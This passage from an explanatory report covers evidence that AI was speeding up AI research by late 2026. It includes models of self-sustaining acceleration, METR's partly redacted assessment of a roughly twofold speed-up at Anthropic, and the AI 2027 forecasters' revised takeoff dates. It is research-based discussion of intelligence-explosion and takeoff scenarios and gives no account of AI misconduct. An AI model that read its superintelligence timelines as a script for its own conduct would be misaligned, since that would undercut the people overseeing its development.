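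If they are right, part of the apparent progress in algorithms came from having more computing power to use them with. Estimates of *r* would then be too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on this analysis, efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

They also suggest why this might not stop an explosion. Laboratories had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale, because they expected to keep buying chips. If the supply stopped growing, AI researchers could look for methods that make better use of the chips they had. The first automated researchers would also start with far more chips than anyone had in 2023, so another discovery like the transformer could still bring gains.

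The 352-fold figure is uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), thousands of times fewer than leading models of 2023. The experiments are good evidence that some methods gain more from scale than others, but weaker evidence of how much more.

### A threshold of 15 percent

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI was to a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. They multiplied the strengths of the three links in the feedback loop: from algorithms to AI's abilities, from abilities to research, and from research back to algorithms. If the result is above 1, progress accelerates by itself, even if AI doesn't do all the research.

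They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes the returns to research equal to 1. In Epoch AI's data, raising a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by one point takes a little over 15 percent more effective compute. Each point therefore has to make research at least 15 percent more productive to supply the effort needed for the next one.

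Nobody has measured this directly. Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose about 9 percent per point, so the loop was probably not sustaining itself.

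Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's survey estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Even those figures may overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research needs more than labour.

But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, so the effect of the latest models could still be above the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the first eight points had made no difference and the last eight had produced the entire fourfold gain, each of the recent points would be worth 19 percent.

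The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With everything else unchanged, tenfold improvement would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate, while 1.5-fold improvement would raise it to about 42 percent. The threshold would also be higher if research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. They may be, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

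Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose two stages of training each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that stage to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient overall. The researchers expect AI to help most where checking results takes little computing power, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take a lot to test.

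### More tasks and cheaper labour

Many models of the feedback assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

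In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to quickly become more efficient and quickly learn to do more tasks. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. If it only learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a return similar to *r* for each kind of improvement, and both returns have to be above 1 for an explosion.

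For efficiency, he estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times cheaper to run each year at a fixed level of performance, while research staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives a return of 1.07.

He measures capability by METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. He also assumes that research tasks can only partly replace one another (σ = 0.61), and from all these inputs he calculates a return of 3.45.

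The capability figure is probably too optimistic. It assumes AI can do every research task up to a certain length, and that METR's tasks have the same spread of lengths as real research. But the agents that tried to answer open research questions failed mainly because they judged ideas badly, and longer time horizons may not fix that. Tadepalli's return has a large margin for such errors. It stays above 1 if he uses the lowest value in his range for either the spread of task lengths or σ, but falls to about 0.5 if he uses the lowest values for both.

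To allow for uncertainty, he ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the ranges in published research.

| Which returns were above 1 | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion follows | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli says the 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion. It is close to half largely because his central estimate for efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

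Tadepalli leaves computing power for experiments out of his model, so he doesn't answer the objection that Whitfill and Wu studied. He also measures the growth of research inputs by staff alone. If he had used the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for staff and computing power together, the efficiency return would be about 0.84. But an explosion could be more likely if AI has better research judgement than any person, which he includes only as a gain in efficiency, or if AI does all of the research, which his model can't describe.

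### How long does each cycle take?

When *r* stays above 1, the basic model implies that AI's abilities will reach infinity. Hardly anyone expects that, but many researchers think such a curve could fit part of a takeoff. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this curve is harder to get than these models imply, because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a better AI can't help build the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the time it takes to finish each one the *generation time*.

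He illustrates why generation time matters with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on. After four years, they have completed infinitely many doublings.

If no cycle can take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and the total improvement that year stays finite however much each one improves AI. Growth toward infinity in a finite time requires the cycle time to shrink toward zero quickly enough. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because steps such as training a new model will probably have a minimum time.

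Progress could still be extremely fast. If each cycle doubled AI's abilities, a year of one-month cycles would improve them about 4,000-fold, and a year of three-month cycles 16-fold. Ord thinks progress might accelerate as machines take over more of each cycle, settle at a much faster steady rate when the cycles can't get shorter, and finally level off as AI approaches its limits. The length of the shortest possible cycle would then largely determine how fast takeoff could become.

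His argument also implies that a few years of data can't show whether growth runs toward infinity, because that depends on how returns change over the whole course of progress. Today's return is some evidence for an explosion if it is above 1 and against one if it is below. An estimate of 1.07 is so close to that threshold, and Tadepalli's data are so rough, that it is very weak evidence either way.

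Like Eth and Davidson, Ord points out that progress could be very fast without self-sustaining acceleration. In his example, a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Why the verdicts differ

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself now. Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if recent trends continued, so he can find an explosion plausible without contradicting them. Ord asks whether growth could run toward infinity, and someone who thinks it can't may still expect a very fast takeoff.

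Their models also treat computing power differently. Cunningham and colleagues count it as a research input but don't know how far labour can replace it. Tadepalli considers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, the need for computing power to run experiments could stop the feedback even if both of Tadepalli's returns are well above 1.

The most useful measurement would be how fast AI gets more efficient when the chips available for research stay fixed. Plausible changes in the rate of efficiency progress can reverse the results of both Cunningham and colleagues' model and Tadepalli's. The historical rate isn't enough, because Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some of the gains depended on laboratories adding more chips.

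Epoch AI's proposed experiments with randomly assigned computing power could measure this. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, and suggest using AI labour instead of people to make the experiment cheaper. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still. Their guesses could be badly wrong, as programmers' estimates of their own speed were in METR's first trial, but managers have at least seen what happens when a team gets more researchers without more computing power, or the reverse.

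## How much was AI speeding up AI research inside the laboratories by late 2026?

Only the laboratories have the records needed to tell how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic and OpenAI published several related figures during 2026, but each company chose what to count. In November, METR published its own estimate after working with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks.

### The laboratories' own figures

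Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged (added to its shared software) in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote an even higher share of the code, but there were only about twice as many code changes per engineer.

People at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applied several standard economic models to this increase. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with him. He also assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before.

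A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that faster coding alone could not produce an eightfold increase in code if researchers used to spend half their time coding and each result still took the same amount of code. Even instant coding would let them produce only twice as many results, and so twice as much code. The increase therefore means that AI also sped up the other half of the job, or that people now write much more code for each result. Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub suggests the second explanation is at least partly right, since programmers there wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software.

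In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and gave no help with the rest, researchers would need 74 percent of the time they used to, which is an uplift of about 1.35 on their labour. The true uplift could be much higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

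That same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Like Anthropic's index, the milestone describes which work AI can do, not how much faster the company's models are improving.

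Both companies described roughly the same remaining weakness in their models. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals.

### Naam's case that nothing had sped up

If AI was making research much faster, models should have been improving faster too. Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that no such acceleration was visible. He read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, and the best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index as rising at about the same rate as it had since 2024.

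Results from Anthropic's released models also partly supported his view. The company tracks them with the AECI, its own version of the index. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend and didn't beat its predecessor. This could be a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, which would not be an acceleration.

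Naam had to judge from what the companies had published. The companies also had newer models they hadn't released, and whether progress had sped up depended partly on how good those models were.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on this question. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to long extracts published by Mowshowitz, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the most sensitive topics were off limits.

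Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, one year's gain would have taken about two years.

METR's overall judgement was more cautious than that interval. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and that team members still disagreed.

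Including unreleased models made a large difference to estimates of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had yet to release. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the newer models rule this out.

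This considerably weakens Naam's case as it applies to Anthropic. METR studied only that company, so the question remains open for OpenAI and for the field as a whole.

Many people hadn't expected the result. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR itself had thought a large acceleration would be surprising. It reasoned that ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce a large acceleration.

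### Was AI the cause?

A new training method can speed up progress at an AI company even if AI isn't making its researchers more productive, and the two causes can look the same on a graph. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for example, found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

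Together, the two estimates imply a smaller effect than "twice as fast" suggests. If AI supplied 80 percent of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have sped up current progress by a factor of about 1.6.

People at Anthropic told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A doubling without fully autonomous work means that a large acceleration can come well before AI takes over the research.

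Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

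This caution followed criticism from METR (2026), which in May had faulted Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In METR's own survey, the gain of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported was in the value of their work, while their median estimate for speed was 3 times. The two estimates can differ because doing a task in a third of the time adds less value if the task wasn't very important.

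### How far can the estimate be trusted?

The AECI covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Agents in the shadow evaluations did well at this kind of work and badly at judging their own ideas, so a doubling on the index needn't mean a doubling in everything AI research requires. METR says it is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-defined tasks.

The old rate might also be a poor baseline. METR gives reasons to think Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 25 percent faster, progress since then would have sped up by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.9.

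The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. Further automation could also speed up progress more. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power, including for experiments, would block progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in the result.

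Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can see the estimate from the benchmark scores, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of how much of the acceleration came from AI.

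METR has reasons to protect its reputation and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models. Tests on released models are only a partial check, because the newest models stay inside the company. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR publication from that month, warns that even in public models, the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

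### Anthropic's public and private estimates

Anthropic's position was closer to METR's than its public statements had suggested. In the risk report it published in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR was able to read, gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a true figure above two was plausible.

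METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had tied a safety threshold to a doubling in the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's research work is plausibly the reason. In its filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks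 Anthropic had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that describing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against the threshold.

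### Why a doubling might require tenfold labour

Cotra thinks a doubling of overall progress is a much bigger change than it sounds, because progress depends on more than researchers. She works backwards from the doubling in three steps to find how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves.

The first step separates the contribution of software from that of training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, triple its old rate. If software had supplied two thirds of the old progress instead of half, it would have to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

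Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, using a standard formula:

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute continues on its previous trend, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, the laboratory kept up with the rising difficulty by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. After several months at double speed, the remaining ideas are harder than they would have been at the old pace, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new one. Cotra therefore settles on roughly 10, but says the figure could plausibly be much higher or lower.

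A tenfold uplift is as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day that passed outside. She stresses that this is different from giving each researcher nine colleagues, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She thinks the company probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

### Does the tenfold figure hold up?

The general conclusion holds if the other inputs stay on their earlier trends, because labour must then speed up by more than overall progress does. The figure of 10 is much less certain. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to the range METR considered plausible. It assumes that software used to supply half of all progress and that AI caused the whole acceleration. The last column lowers labour's weight in research from one half to one third, the value Epoch AI used in one of its calculations for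 OpenAI.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour uplift, equal weights | Labour uplift, one-third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.9 times as fast | 2.8 times | 8 times | 22 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

METR's guess about AI's share lowers the figure. If Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, then AI roughly doubled the speed of its software progress. With equal weights, that requires about a fourfold labour uplift.

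Allowing for ideas getting harder to find could raise this figure a lot. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs have to triple each year to keep algorithms improving threefold a year, so each extra year's worth of software progress makes the next improvement three times as hard to find. If software progress ran at 2.8 times its old pace for six months, it would get 0.9 years ahead of the old trend, and ideas would be about 2.7 times as hard to find. Research effort would then have to be about 7.5 times the old trend, and with equal weights labour would have to be nearly 60 times as productive. After only three months at that pace, labour would have to be about 21 times as productive.

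Nobody at Anthropic claims anything like a 60-fold uplift, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Ideas may be getting harder to find more slowly than the historical estimates suggest, which would make a self-sustaining acceleration easier. The AECI may overstate the progress. AI may also save experiment compute as well as labour, by catching bugs or predicting results.

Anthropic may instead have progressed faster because it gave its researchers more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate input, and Cotra assumes that it grew no faster than before. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend predicted, the labour uplift needed to explain any given pace of progress would be half as large.

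Labour may also be harder to substitute for experiment compute than Cotra's formula implies. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal starting weights, even unlimited labour couldn't make software progress 2.8 times as fast. So if METR is right about the cause, its result is evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, at least so far.

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. This agreement adds little support, because reasonable changes to her assumptions give anything from about 3 to more than 50, and the polls are also unreliable.

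### Will the acceleration continue?

Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration could compound, as better AI helps researchers improve AI even faster. She says a naive extrapolation of this pattern leads to superintelligence within a year. METR also sees a significant risk that further progress will cause faster acceleration.

A doubling of Anthropic's research pace doesn't establish that the pace will keep rising, because it could stay at twice the old rate. Without more staff or chips, it would keep rising only if each additional point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by more than about 15 percent, Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over a year, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of that year. Some of METR's evidence suggested it was, but the three newest models are too few to establish a trend.

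## How have the authors of AI 2027 and other forecasters revised their predictions?

In November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the *AI 2027* team announced that they expected an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. They had moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, partly because of new evidence about AI and partly because they rebuilt the model that produced the dates.

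### The scenario and its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, after leaving OpenAI in 2024. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents are clumsy assistants in 2025. By March 2027 they can do all of the company's coding, and by December they are superintelligent.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the timing by estimating, for each milestone, how long people would need to reach the next one without AI's help and how much AI would speed them up. A speed-up of 5 means one week of work on AI software with AI's help achieves as much as five weeks without it.

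| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast | Speed-up of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | |

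The company would run 30 copies of the superhuman coder for each of its researchers, and each copy would work 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would make coding about 100 times faster. They expect software progress to be only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what the results mean. If the speed-up then averaged about 11 times on the way to the Superhuman AI Researcher, four years of human work would take a little over four months.

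The forecast assumes no growth in training compute. Its last steps are extremely uncertain. The 80 percent range for the work between the superintelligent AI researcher and full superintelligence runs from 2.4 to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The two forecasters later added a note that they had relied substantially on intuition.

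The story also moves faster than its authors expected. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later because they considered a long delay much more plausible than a much earlier arrival. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2034.

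### Why the dates moved later in 2025

The blogger titotal published a long critique of AI 2027's timelines model in June 2025. One version of that model extended METR's trend in time horizons and gave a lot of weight to curves on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. Such a curve is so steep that it can predict a superhuman coder within a few years even if AI starts out much weaker. The blogger argued that the forecasters had offered little evidence for the curve and that it fitted earlier AI models badly.

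In July, Eli Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he attributes the change to corrections to the model and to METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 in August after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, and said in November that events were running somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario.

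The AI Futures Project replaced its model in December with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The post announcing it also considers simpler methods, such as extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI companies. That revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this method some weight but preferred to project AI's abilities, because revenue trends often change and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI.

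The new model has three stages:

- AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the *Automated Coder*, an AI that the leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such an AI needs. Partial automation speeds up research along the way.
- AI takes over the choice and interpretation of experiments. As its research taste improves, the company learns more from each experiment. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over all of AI research.
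- AI improves itself from there to superintelligence. Progress accelerates if better research taste makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and slows if it doesn't.

In the new model, full coding automation comes three to five years later than in the old one, mainly because AI speeds up research much less before that point. Slower early progress delays every later milestone, even if takeoff is just as fast once it begins.

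Newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. The AI 2027 team objected that the reports had compared the most likely year, which the scenario used, with the new model's median. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The new model can't explain most of Kokotajlo's change, because he had already reached "around 2030" before it came out. The last two years of Lifland's shift came from the model's early results.

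### METR's simpler model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa proposed an alternative to the AI Futures Model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He counted 33 adjustable inputs in the AI Futures Model. Changing one of them, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too loosely defined for anyone to determine that input's value.

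His own model has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons. *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do:

growth in *S* per year = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

In the first term, people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so once AI can do 99 percent of tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β, as in Jones's equation, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The share of tasks AI can do, *f*, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100 percent.

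Kwa guessed that AI could do 25 to 50 percent of research tasks in January 2026, and that efficiency was growing fivefold a year. The median date for 99 percent automation was 2032. Changing most inputs made little difference, but the date moved later if ideas quickly got harder to find or if automation required large gains in efficiency. It moved past 2036 only when both of these inputs were near the unfavourable end of his range.

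The model gives an early date even though Kwa ruled out full automation and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. This suggests that a forecast of automated research in the early 2030s doesn't depend on those assumptions in the AI Futures Model. The result is weaker as independent confirmation, because Kwa took his inputs largely from other timelines models and from asking around, and he spent only about 15 hours on the model. It also doesn't estimate the length of takeoff from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence, since it leaves out research taste.

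### The revisions side by side

The table lists each milestone's date separately from the wait that follows it. After 2025 the project mostly forecast the date of *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every mental task. Superintelligence would come later. The waits in the December entries are the differences between each forecaster's two medians.

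| Forecast | Date of milestone | Time from there to superintelligence | Main cause of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: 2027 or 2028 in the models, 2030 for Lifland | About 1 year, if the coder came in March 2027 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | About 1 year (Kokotajlo) or 3 years (Lifland) to top-expert AI, then longer | Changed model, plus slower progress for Kokotajlo |
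| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Little changed | New evidence |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: slightly earlier than in April | Somewhat longer in the model | Changed model |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | Possibly only months to top-expert AI, which has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 | New evidence |

The November revision is larger than the difference between the dates. The forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher before the date Kokotajlo had given in April for an Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone.

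### April and August 2026

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), coding agents had improved faster than its forecasters expected. The forecasters switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo then lowered his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 months to 4.5.

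Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he also lowered the 80 percent time horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At his new doubling time, this moves his forecast about six months earlier. Perhaps a third of his eighteen-month revision therefore came from lowering this requirement and not from the trend in time horizons.

The forecasters also graded *AI 2027* against events and found progress running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The project itself estimated that AI's uplift to research, which matters most for takeoff, was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. The project replied by pointing to the leading companies' revenue, which had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

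By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. Its forecasters had also found two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on revenue and one based on coding uplift. They preferred the second, which assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was multiplying programmers' productivity by 2 and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. He also estimated that the gain, meaning the multiplier minus one, doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction for one unusually good model, the date would be late 2027.

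All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is somewhat reassuring after Kwa's criticism, since the uplift method depends much less on whether growth is faster than exponential. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged they might have leaned toward their existing views without realising it, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his inputs.

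The August model also predicted a slower takeoff. It added the time a company needs to train a new model before a better algorithm takes effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland both adjusted the model's results toward a faster takeoff in their own forecasts. Lifland did so mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

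The project also clarified that its dates now assumed nobody would deliberately slow AI down. Earlier forecasts hadn't consistently made this assumption, so small differences between them and the August dates don't mean much.

### November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say METR's report on Anthropic was their most important reason for changing their forecasts. They attribute 80 percent of the 1.9-fold acceleration METR reported to AI, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level.

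The apparent 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress surprised even the most bullish forecasters. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the project's reconstruction of *AI 2027* doesn't reach 1.7 until about April 2027. The real acceleration therefore seemed to be five months ahead of the story. That figure covers all AI progress, while the speed-ups in *Takeoff Forecast* cover only software. If software used to supply half of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software progress to go 2.4 times as fast, still well short of the fivefold speed-up that *Takeoff Forecast* gives for a superhuman coder.

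The forecasters then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
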